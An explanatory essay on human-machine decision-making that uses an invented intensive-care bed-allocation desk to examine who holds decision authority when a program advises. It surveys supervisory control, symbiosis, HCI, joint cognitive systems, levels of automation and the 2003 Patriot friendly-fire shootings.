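# Human-machine decision-making and who holds decision authority when machines advise

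## What happens in a decision made with machine advice

In human-machine decision-making, people and machines make decisions together. Most often the machine gives advice, which means any output that a person may follow or reject before the decision takes effect, such as a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a drafted analysis. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) gives the example of a navigation system that proposes routes to a driver. A program that marks a possible tumour on a scan for a doctor also gives advice. The person normally holds decision authority, the power to decide which option goes ahead. Engineers, computer scientists, organisation theorists and lawyers have studied this arrangement, and much of their work concerns how much of that power the person keeps once a machine has prepared the choice.

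### An invented example: four patients and two beds

In a hypothetical regional health service with six hospitals, a doctor who has no bed for a patient needing intensive care sends a request to a coordination desk. A program collects the requests, estimates each patient's chances, and prints a ranked list with a proposed bed beside each name. A duty officer with long experience of intensive care must approve each transfer before an ambulance leaves.

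Coordinators and programs like those in this example exist. *Structured ICU resource management in a pandemic is associated with favorable outcome* (Klein, Bellmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how a single coordinator in the Austrian province of Tyrol arranged the transfer of COVID-19 patients from outlying hospitals to the university hospital in Innsbruck in 2020. One trigger for a transfer was a fall in the region's spare capacity below 10%. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes CONNECT-AI, a platform that combined patient data with bed occupancy to help route ambulances.

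That night, the invented service has two free beds and four requests waiting. One bed is at the university hospital, which can provide dialysis (treatment in which a machine does the work of the kidneys). The other is at a small coastal hospital, which cannot.

| Patient | Time of request | Estimated survival without a bed | Estimated survival with a bed | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
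| A | 20:40 | 10% | 28% | 18 |
| B | 21:15 | 45% | 80% | 35 |
| C | 21:30 | 75% | 95% | 20 |
| D (needs dialysis) | 18:05 | 60% | 84% | 24 |

The program ranks by gain, so the officer's screen lists B, D, C, A. The program proposes the university hospital for B, because its bed is nearer, and the coastal hospital for C. For D, it shows "no suitable bed".

### The steps, and what the machine can settle at each

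The National Academies define a decision narrowly, as the act of choosing among options, and treat the deliberation before it as part of the decision-making process. Mitchell, in *A Basic Decision Making Model*, takes a wider view, in which decision-making runs from recognising a problem to carrying out the choice and learning from it. The wider view suits the bed desk better, since most of the program's work falls outside the moment of choice. On that view there are eight steps: framing the problem, listing the options, gathering evidence, ranking, choosing, approving, acting and reviewing. They need not come in this order. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, sets out several such lists and prefers the models in which people return to earlier steps, for instance to look for new options when none of the first ones will do.

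Framing means saying what the decision is for. In the table, the first bed goes to a different patient under each rule, although the evidence is identical. Ranking by urgency puts A first, by the chance of surviving in the bed C, by gain B, and by order of request D. Each rule has some merit. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026) makes no recommendation on whether clinicians' judgment should take precedence over chronological order when beds run short, or on whether to use a formal triage tool at all, because the evidence is insufficient. So somebody at the service picked "gain", perhaps a year ago in a meeting with the supplier, and the officer works under that choice each evening.

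It is also possible that nobody chose the rule. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that a system's objectives can be implicit in its training data, in which case the engineer may not know what they are. If the service had trained its program to imitate the transfers that earlier officers approved, the list would reproduce whatever those officers favoured, including habits that none of them would openly defend.

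The list of options is short because the program can propose only transfers into free beds. It leaves out calling in two more nurses to open a third bed, moving a recovering patient out of intensive care, and waiting an hour. Hansson describes a screening routine that people use to eliminate plainly inferior alternatives when a search turns up more than they can examine closely. At the bed desk, the program does this screening by removing every request with an estimated gain below ten points. Tonight it removed a fifth patient, E, whose estimated gain was eight, and the officer has never heard of E.

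The evidence also reaches her in finished form. The 45% figure for patient B rests on laboratory values, a ward doctor's notes and the averages that the program inserts where nobody has taken a measurement. The screen shows the 45% but not that any measurements were missing. Bed counts can also be out of date. *Statewide Transfer Coordination and Patient Transfer Rates Among Hospitals During Occupancy Stress* (Richert, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the transfer centres that eight US states set up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Seven of the eight relied on hospitals to send in their bed numbers by hand.

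The service meant to give the ranking step to the machine, and the machine does all of it. B scores 35 points and D scores 24, but if each estimate could easily be off by fifteen points, their order is close to a guess. Whether the officer learns this, or sees only what looks like a comfortable lead, depends on what a designer decided to fit on the screen.

Choosing and approving are separate steps, though they look like one. Choosing means picking one of several options, while approving means permitting an option that someone or something has already picked. In one of the models that Hansson presents, authorization is a separate routine in which the people who made the choice seek consent from higher up. Here, the program makes the choice and the duty officer authorizes it. She can still reopen the choice, for instance by reading D's notes, telephoning the ward, and swapping two names. *Designing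 Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research that people and AI systems carry out jointly, treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. An officer with nine other calls waiting may have the right to do all of this but no time to do it.

Rules also determine which cases reach the officer. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside a physical system and mirror its state, notes that the conditions for acting are generally fixed in advance. Under the invented service's rule, the officer approves each transfer, but nobody has to approve leaving a patient where they are. Patient A stays on an ordinary ward tonight, with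 no record that anyone decided this.

People then act on the decision. An ambulance crew collects B if the receiving hospital agrees. None of the eight state centres that Richert and colleagues describe could compel a hospital to accept a patient. The program can affect this step too. If it reserves the bed and alerts the crew as soon as it proposes a transfer, approving the transfer takes one click, but rejecting it means cancelling arrangements already under way.

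In the last step, a month later, the service reviews how the transferred patients fared. If the program logs only those patients, the reviewers will learn a good deal about B and C but nothing about whether D should have gone instead. They will then base next year's ranking rule on that record.

### Why one bed is never only one bed

A systemic decision task is a decision with many interacting parts and several participants, in which each choice changes the options left for others. Allocating hospital beds is an example, because giving a bed to one patient leaves one fewer for everyone else. Reading a single scan barely qualifies, if at all, because a doctor who calls a shadow harmless doesn't change the next patient's scan.

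Assume that, apart from dialysis, a patient gains equally from either bed. The program's plan sends B to the university hospital and C to the coast, for a combined gain of 35 + 20 = 55 points, or 0.55 additional expected survivors. But B does not need dialysis. Sending B to the coast and D to the university hospital would raise the combined gain to 35 + 24 = 59 points. The program missed this plan because it worked down the list one patient at a time and gave each the nearest suitable bed. An officer who approves transfers one at a time will miss it in the same way. If asked whether B should go to the university hospital, she can check B's file and correctly answer that B will do well there, but B would then take the bed that D could have used.

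To catch it, she has to compare whole plans. She can do that tonight because there are only nine ways to fill both beds once D is ruled out for the coast. With twenty patients and eight beds, any of which would suit any patient, there would be about five billion. No person could compare that many, which is a good reason to use a machine, but it also means the officer is least able to check the machine's work when she most needs its help.

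The effects extend beyond the waiting list. The SESLHD's *Critical Care Bed Management Procedure*, from a public health district in Sydney, warns of delayed admissions, longer stays in the emergency department and cancelled surgery when patients who are ready to leave intensive care cannot move to a ward. The surgeon whose operation is cancelled had no part in the decision that caused it. Physicians who do this work take such effects into account. According to *The Impact of the Critical Care Resuscitation Unit on Quaternary Care Accessibility*, the physician in charge of a Baltimore resuscitation unit that receives critically ill patients from across Maryland sets the priority of a transfer by the patient's needs, the available resources and the other transfers on their way. A patient-by-patient ranking leaves out those other transfers.

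### Advice, automation and autonomy

The word "advice" means that a person may still reject the output, while the other two words describe the machine. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines a system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The program that refreshes the bed counts every five minutes and the filter that removed patient E are both automated.

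Autonomy is harder to define because the authorities disagree. The same standard reserves the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. The bed program would meet that definition only if it could, for example, drop survival as its aim on its own and start ranking patients by how soon they would free the bed. The German research institute bidt, in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, objects that this contradicts several other definitions, in which people set the goal and the system works out how to reach it. The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated that autonomy to it. In this sense, a program that re-estimates its survival figures every night from new outcomes has more autonomy than one whose figures were fixed by an engineer. The OECD's definition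 is more useful for the bed desk, since almost no working system would meet the stricter one.

Van Rooy treats automation and autonomy as two separate dimensions, and the bed program shows why. It is highly automated but has little autonomy, and its output is advice. If the approval step were removed, so that ambulances left as soon as the list appeared, the list would no longer be advice, even though the ranking program itself would be unchanged.

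### Deciding, influencing and answering for the result

Some authors use "decision" for whatever a program puts out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) does so explicitly, and the ISO/IEC standard lists decisions among the outputs of AI systems, along with forecasts and recommendations. In that usage, the program decides every time it prints a list, which leaves no separate word for what the officer adds. Four plainer meanings distinguish the roles.

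- To decide is to settle which option goes ahead while being able to settle it otherwise. The officer decides when she compares the two plans and sends D instead of C.
- To influence a decision is to change which option is likely to go ahead without having the power to settle it. The analyst who set the ten-point cutoff influenced tonight's transfers and is at home asleep.
- To be responsible for a task is to have the duty of doing it properly. The ward doctor is responsible for the accuracy of the notes on patient B.
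- To be accountable is to have to answer for an outcome to someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. If D dies, the officer must account to the service's board for the transfers she signed.

Writers also use "accountability" in different ways. Zheng and colleagues use it to mean that contributions, objections and the responses to them remain traceable. That would help the officer give her account, but it does not determine who has to give one.

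Different people can hold these roles, and the machine can partly fill some of them. Zheng and colleagues note that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right of final approval. The bed program shapes the officer's decision in this way every night. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that machine outputs can acquire authority through organisational rules, although the system does not hold authority as a human role-holder does. The program's list would gain authority in this way if the officer had to give written reasons for departing from it but not for following it. According to the OECD, responsibility for harm ultimately rests with humans. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) adds that making a person formally accountable gives little assurance if that person cannot see the grounds of the decision or intervene effectively.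 Organisation theorists call the recognised right to decide formal authority, and effective control of the choice real authority.

At 22:10 the officer reads the list for forty seconds and approves both transfers, B to the university hospital and C to the coast. Other people chose the ranking rule and the cutoff, and a program assembled the evidence, ranked the patients and matched them to beds. She could have refused, and neither transfer could go ahead without her approval. In what sense does the officer decide?

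## How research has described the person and the machine

Researchers would give different answers about the duty officer because they describe her job differently. Some would call her the machine's operator, others its supervisor, user or partner. Each description implies a view of what the machine is for, what counts as doing well and who is in charge, though its supporters rarely argue for their view of who is in charge.

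### Operator and supervisor

The oldest description comes from the engineering field of human-machine interaction (HMI). *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of 1940 to 1985, traces it to the Second World War, when engineers built workspaces too small for large operators and put controls out of reach of small ones. Psychologists and doctors helped correct such errors. From the mid-1950s, researchers also modelled the person with the equations they already used for machines. For tasks such as steering, the best models predicted human responses with 95% accuracy.

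In this tradition the person is an operator and the machine is part of a "controlled process". *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines a controlled process as a machine or natural system that a person or another machine forces to meet a given criterion, such as an aircraft that a pilot holds at a set altitude. The operator succeeds by meeting the criterion and decides how to meet it, but somebody else sets it.

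Once computers could run the process themselves, the operator began to supervise them. In what Sheridan calls supervisory control, a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and gives the computer subgoals, which it pursues automatically. The person's six jobs are to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, notice when it fails or finishes, intervene in emergencies, and learn from experience. The history compares this person to the supervisor of a human subordinate.

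Sheridan also divides the computer's work into passing on commands, like a company's production staff, and answering questions and giving advice, like its research staff. The ranked list at the bed desk is advice. A program that also reserved beds and alerted crews would be passing on commands too, and an officer could easily miss the difference.

In a preliminary experiment, Sheridan's group tested one way of sharing the planning by asking people to find a path across a display on which brighter points carried larger rewards. People could not easily see the best path. Results were also poor when they chose a few points and the computer joined them by taking the most rewarding next step each time. Results were much better when people chose the points and the computer calculated the best route between them. The bed program uses the step-by-step method that did badly here. A computer could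 have solved this small game alone, so the finding matters mainly for larger problems, where searching every path takes too much computation.

### Symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider envisioned a close partnership between person and machine. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957, and reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs or converting other people's figures into a comparable form. Once he had the graphs, he saw the answer immediately. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate.

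Licklider proposed to couple people and computers tightly enough to think together. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work of preparing for decisions, fast enough to keep pace with the person. The partnership would succeed if the two together did intellectual work much better than a person alone.

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of such ideas, Tong (2026) reads Licklider's proposal as a partnership of equals and contrasts it with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for tools that extend a person's abilities. Licklider's own words partly support that reading, since he wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". But he gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, and he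 left the final evaluation to people. He expected this arrangement to be temporary, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, though the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

He also described an arrangement that he did not count as symbiosis. Designers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and keep people on to do the remaining work. These people are there "more to help than to be helped". An officer whose work has been reduced to approving a list is closer to this arrangement than to symbiosis.

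### User and tool

In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), Xu, Dainoff and colleagues trace human-computer interaction (HCI) to the personal computers of the 1980s, whose developers at first ignored the needs of ordinary users. HCI researchers describe the person as a user with their own task and the machine as a tool for doing it. Success means the user can do the task accurately and without undue effort. The user decides, almost by definition, just as a writer using a word processor chooses the words.

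According to *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman introduced the term "direct manipulation" in 1983 for a new class of interfaces. The user sees the objects of interest on the screen, acts on them by pointing or dragging instead of typing commands, and can immediately see and reverse each small step. Dragging a file into a folder is an example.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory worked on software agents, programs that act for a user without step-by-step instructions. Her e-mail agent monitored how a person handled messages and learned to predict the person's next action. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action when its confidence was above the lower threshold and carried it out when its confidence was above the higher one.

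Maes and Shneiderman debated at the CHI conference in 1997, in a panel titled *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). According to the conference's press release, the case for direct manipulation was that agents work autonomously, but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment (CHI 97, 1997). Maes argued that people would have to delegate because computers were taking on more tasks than anyone could watch over, and their users had less training. She also thought that an agent needed a good interface so that the user could inspect and control it.

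That concession narrows the gap, and Krishna, in course slides on the debate, asks whether the two views were really at odds. Horvitz proposed combining them. His Lookout program estimated from an incoming message how likely the user was to want a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Even so, a user decides each action under direct manipulation, but with an agent the user sets a rule in advance, and the agent applies it to cases the user may never see. At the bed desk, a rule like this hid patient E from the officer, who had not set it.

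### The pair as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treated the person and the machine together as the unit of study. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person is a cognitive system, a program may be one, and the two working together form another, the joint cognitive system. They add that the operator has a model of the machine and the machine has an image of the operator. The designer must match that image to the real person, and in the bed program it is an image of someone with time to check.

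In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) imagines a computer consultant that asks the user for data and offers a solution, which the user can accept or override. Its designers judge it by how often the machine is right. Woods argues that they have in effect made the user an interface between the machine and the world, who fetches the data and filters out bad answers. He would instead judge the person and machine together, by whether they do better than either could alone.

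The consultant also puts its user in what Woods calls a responsibility/authority double-bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Some users will then find grounds to reject every solution, while others will accept every one because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods cites reports of the same bind with earlier decision aids and in automated industry. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist usually avoids it, because the specialist takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

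Woods draws a better model of advice from two studies of people who advised university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the exchange, asked for specific facts and handed down a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the successful sessions, both sides helped to define the problem. Woods therefore wants machines that can answer questions such as "What would happen if x?" or criticise the person's plan. The person stays in charge, and the machine works like a member of staff. He argues largely by analogy with human advisers, and he wrote that very little was known about what affects people's ability to filter another decision maker's solutions.

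### Human-centred AI

Shneiderman has since applied the idea of the tool to AI. According to Tong, Shneiderman wants machines to be "supertools", which leave the person in control and responsibility clear, and he rejects talk of them as teammates. He counts a system as successful if it is reliable, safe and trustworthy and strengthens people's confidence in their own abilities. He also argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a good design scores high on both. He objects to older scales of automation, which treat the two as opposite ends of one line. Tong's example is a digital camera, which adjusts for light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer controls the picture.

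A bed program could combine automation with human control, as the camera does, if the officer could set limits, such as keeping one bed free for emergencies, and have the program search again. If her only control is an approval button, more automation gives her more to approve. Automation and human control are therefore independent only when designers add controls that still work as automation increases.

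Xu and colleagues also favour human-centred AI. In a table comparing conventional automation with AI-based systems, they write for both that the human "must be the ultimate decision maker". They list this as a characteristic of the systems, but it is a claim about how the systems should work. They also warn that unless developers follow a human-centred approach, people are not guaranteed the final say in unexpected situations.

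Xu, Gao and Ge (2024), in *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science*, set these traditions in a longer sequence of seven.

| Era | Field or framework | What researchers study |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Early ergonomics | How to divide tasks between people and machines with different abilities |
| Computer | Engineering psychology | How perception, memory and mental load affect performance |
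| Computer | Human-computer interaction | How to adapt the machine, as a tool, to its user |
| Computer and intelligence | Neuroergonomics | How brain activity relates to performance at work |
| Intelligence | Human-AI joint cognitive system | How a person and an AI agent work as teammates |
| Intelligence | Human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem | How many such systems work together |
| Intelligence | Intelligent sociotechnical systems | How technology, people, organisations and society fit together |

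The division into eras is neater than the actual history, since the idea of the joint cognitive system dates from 1983. The last two rows still add something new, because earlier work mostly concerned one person and one machine, whereas a bed desk involves six hospitals, ambulance crews and a board.

The wider view also makes it harder to say which human is in control. Xu, Gao and Ge (2022) insist in *New paradigmatic orientations and research agenda of human factors science* that the human leads the team and has final control in an emergency. They add that if a self-driving car's system fails or its driver is incapacitated, an operator in a control centre could take over remotely. The human with final control would then be the operator rather than the person in the car.

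### Qian Xuesen and human-machine fusion

Qian Xuesen, the engineer who led China's early missile programme, arrived at the idea of human leadership by studying very large systems. In 1990 he, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei published a paper on "open complex giant systems", such as an economy or the human body, which have too many kinds of interacting parts for a single model to capture. In their method, metasynthesis, experts from several fields pool their experience and propose a judgement, for instance that a rise in food prices will do less harm if wages rise with it. Analysts turn the judgement into a model, add data and run it on a computer. The experts examine the results, revise the model or the judgement, and repeat the process until they accept the conclusion.

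In metasynthesis, the person is one of a group of experts who use a computer to test their beliefs. The method succeeds when it produces a conclusion that the experts accept and that is supported by numbers. Qian's rule was that people and computers should work together, with people in the lead. Because the method is slow, it would be better suited to the meeting that chose "gain" as the ranking rule than to the officer's approvals at 22:10.

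Recent work on human-machine fusion draws on both Qian and Licklider. The review *Human-machine Collaborative Decision-making* cites Qian's 1990 paper, and *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one of his speeches, on engineering people, machines and their environment as one system. Li and colleagues use "fusion" to mean combining human intuition and grasp of context with the machine's speed and ability to handle large amounts of data. They define success as decisions that are more accurate, more explainable and more robust.

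Both reviews relax Qian's rule. *Human-machine Collaborative Decision-making* describes intelligent machines as able to act as peers in a decision. Li and colleagues distinguish three modes: people lead when a task is open-ended and highly uncertain, machines lead when uncertainty is lower, and the two work as equals when their strengths complement each other. They add that fusion systems cannot yet operate independently where safety is critical, because trust mechanisms are imperfect and ethical constraints apply.

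### Three meanings of HMI

The abbreviation "HMI" has several meanings in this literature. IEEE's *Human Machine Interaction* uses it for human-machine interaction, the study of how operators communicate with, control and receive information from machines. In a factory, it usually means the human-machine interface, the panel or screen itself. In some papers it stands for human-machine intelligence, the combined ability of the two. The Chinese term *renji jiaohu* literally means "human-machine interaction", but Xu and colleagues also use it for human-computer interaction (HCI), so it can be translated into English as either HMI or HCI.

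The confusion makes findings ambiguous. "Better HMI improves decisions" could mean that a clearer screen shows the officer which measurements are missing, that she decides better when she can ask the program for another plan, or that she and the program together save more patients. A designer can supply the screen and a way to ask for another plan, but saving more patients is an outcome, and evidence that officers like the new screen does not show that more patients were saved.

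### Two diagnoses of one bad transfer

The officer approved a plan worth 55 points when another was worth 59, with B at the coast and D at the university hospital. Supervisory control and the joint cognitive system lead to different accounts of what went wrong.

An engineer thinking in terms of supervisory control would check which of the supervisor's six jobs had failed, and would find two in this case. Whoever instructed the program had it place patients one at a time, and the officer monitoring it did not notice the resulting error. The engineer would then change the program to compare whole plans and train the officer to catch such errors.

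Someone who studies the officer and the program as a pair would say that the program followed its rule and B's transfer was reasonable on its own, but the plan was bad because of how the two were connected. The program presented a finished answer and marked D "no suitable bed", although D would have had one if B had moved. On this diagnosis, the officer needs a way to check what happens if B goes to the coast.

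The difference shows on a later night with the same patients, after the service has adopted the engineer's remedy. The program now prints the 59-point plan and the officer approves it. Suppose she could have called in two nurses to open a third bed, an option the program never proposes. B, C and D would all have had places, for a gain of 79 points. The engineer would see the night as a success, but someone who studies the officer and program together would see the same failure as before, because nothing prompted the officer to use what she knew. Reprogramming is still the sensible first repair, since it is probably cheap and takes none of her time, but it leaves her job unchanged.

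### What the descriptions leave out about authority

In Sheridan's diagrams of supervisory control, objectives enter from outside. That is reasonable when the objective is an altitude, which pilots and engineers rarely dispute. At the bed desk, however, a model that starts after the ranking rule has been chosen leaves out the people who chose it. Sheridan suggests that deciding what is good may be the last role left to the human supervisor, but the officer at the bed desk does not have even that role.

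Licklider assigns functions to people and computers but does not say what should happen when they disagree. He does notice that when a computer suggests the course a person's intuition already favoured, their contributions are hard to separate. He treated this as a problem of analysis, but it would become a problem of accountability if a board asked the officer to explain a death.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) research has a different gap, because it describes a user who has their own task and can stop using a bad tool. The officer did not choose the program and cannot stop using it. Controlling the screen also doesn't let her decide the outcome, since the receiving hospital can still refuse the patient.

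Treating the person and the machine as one system hides who holds authority. Two bed desks could save the same number of patients even if the officer at one overrides the program freely and the officer at the other is reprimanded by her manager each time she does. A measure of joint performance would not show this difference. Woods's double-bind comes closest to describing the second desk, but he presents it mainly as a fault in the machine's design, and a designer cannot stop a manager from reprimanding the officer.

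Human-centred AI puts "the human" in charge but does not specify which human, as the example of the remotely driven car shows. The work on fusion leaves open who chooses the mode. If machines lead when uncertainty is low, someone or something must judge how uncertain each case is. If a program makes that judgement, it also determines when a person takes part in the decision.

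## Levels of automation and the division of a decision

Engineers first divided work between people and machines by comparing what each did better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of each. People were better than the machines of the time at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

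A designer could go down the lists and give each function to whichever side was better at it. Some entries are now out of date, since a bed program can store and recall far more patient records than any duty officer. The method's main gap is that it deals only with ability, and updating the entries would not fix that. If the program estimates survival more accurately than the officer, the method assigns that task to the program but does not determine whether she may set an estimate aside.

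### The ten levels

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten ways to share a task between a person and a computer. Most later authors use the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
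| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

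Such scales soon appeared in guidance for working engineers. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low.

The biggest step for decision authority is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person acts, but from level 6 the computer's choice goes ahead unless the person stops it. If the duty officer takes a long telephone call and never looks at her screen, patient B waits at level 5, whereas at level 6 an ambulance collects B.

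The scale also combines several features of automation that can vary independently. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. A program could, for example, act without permission and still show the officer every option it had rejected, but the scale has no level for that.

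### The four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought that one number was too coarse to describe a whole system. They divided a task into four functions, loosely modelled on the stages of human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level. The levels below for the bed desk are rough, and another analyst might rate some of them a step or two higher or lower.

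| Function | What happens at the bed desk | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The program collects requests and refreshes the bed counts. Where a measurement is missing, it inserts an average and does not tell the officer. | 7 for the bed counts, 10 for the averages |
| Analysing it | The program estimates each patient's survival with and without a bed, and shows the results. | 7 |
| Selecting an action | The program proposes one bed for each patient it can place, and the officer accepts or rejects the proposal. | 4 |
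| Carrying it out | A crew collects the patient. In some versions, the program reserves the bed as soon as it proposes a transfer. | 1 for the journey, 7 for the reservation |

"Level 4" for selection means that the program makes suggestions and the officer decides, but most of the program's influence is in the rows above selection.

Suppose the service worries about this influence and removes both the ranking and the proposals, leaving one figure beside each name. Selection falls to level 1, because the officer now gets no help in choosing. Suppose also that she goes by the figures. If they show the gain in survival, B and D have the highest, and she arrives at the 59-point plan that the program missed. If they show the chance of survival with a bed, C (95%) and D (84%) have the highest, and she sends those two for a combined gain of 44 points. Both designs are at level 1 for selection,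 but the officer chooses differently because the analysis has changed.

The cutoff that removed patient E is hard to place in the table. It could be analysis at level 10, because it runs without notifying anyone, or equally selection at level 3, because it narrows the options to a few. The classification makes no difference for E, since no person considered the case. The four functions also omit two of the steps at the bed desk, framing the problem and reviewing the results, so the table does not cover the meeting at which somebody picked "gain".

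### The veto level in the 2003 Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can run at level 5 or level 6. In semi-automatic mode (level 5), it does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. He accepts that automatic mode has its place, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct, and a large salvo could overwhelm the crew. But the designers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

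During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

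They had followed their rules. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board looked for causes further back:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought that they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
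- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second form of identification, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

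The board added that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Of the four functions, analysis was decisive. Once the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile, the rules permitted the crew to fire, and they had been trained to do so. It is less clear how automated the selection step was that night. The Ministry's account, in which the crew had to decide and then launched, resembles level 5. Hawley traces both shootings to the army's adoption of automatic mode, which is level 6. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic".

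The distinction probably made little difference to the crew. At either level, they had a minute, a label they had learned to trust, and very little to check it against. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. Both wordings concern time, but the crew also lacked information that would have given them a reason to stop. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

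Commanders then tried to put a person back into the decision. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. A Patriot unit still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 under this rule. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the aircraft.

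On paper, the standby rule had moved Patriot from level 6 back to something like level 5, since no missile could launch without a human order. The director gave that order without realising, or remembering, that it amounted to approval. An army board later recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

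Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Measured against all the friendly aircraft that Patriot could have fired on, the error rate was tiny. The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, which makes millions of possible sightings. If there were two million, two wrong shots would be one error in a million. The board judged that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A veto can work well in one of these settings and badly in the other at the same level of automation.

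The board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Air Force went further and withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. This rule was firmly level 5. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

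### The dispute over levels

Sidney Dekker and David Woods had attacked this approach the year before the shootings, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. Dekker and Woods argue that both the lists and the levels depend on the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. In their view, automation changes the job by giving people new tasks and new ways to fail, and a number for how much the machine does cannot describe this. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together.

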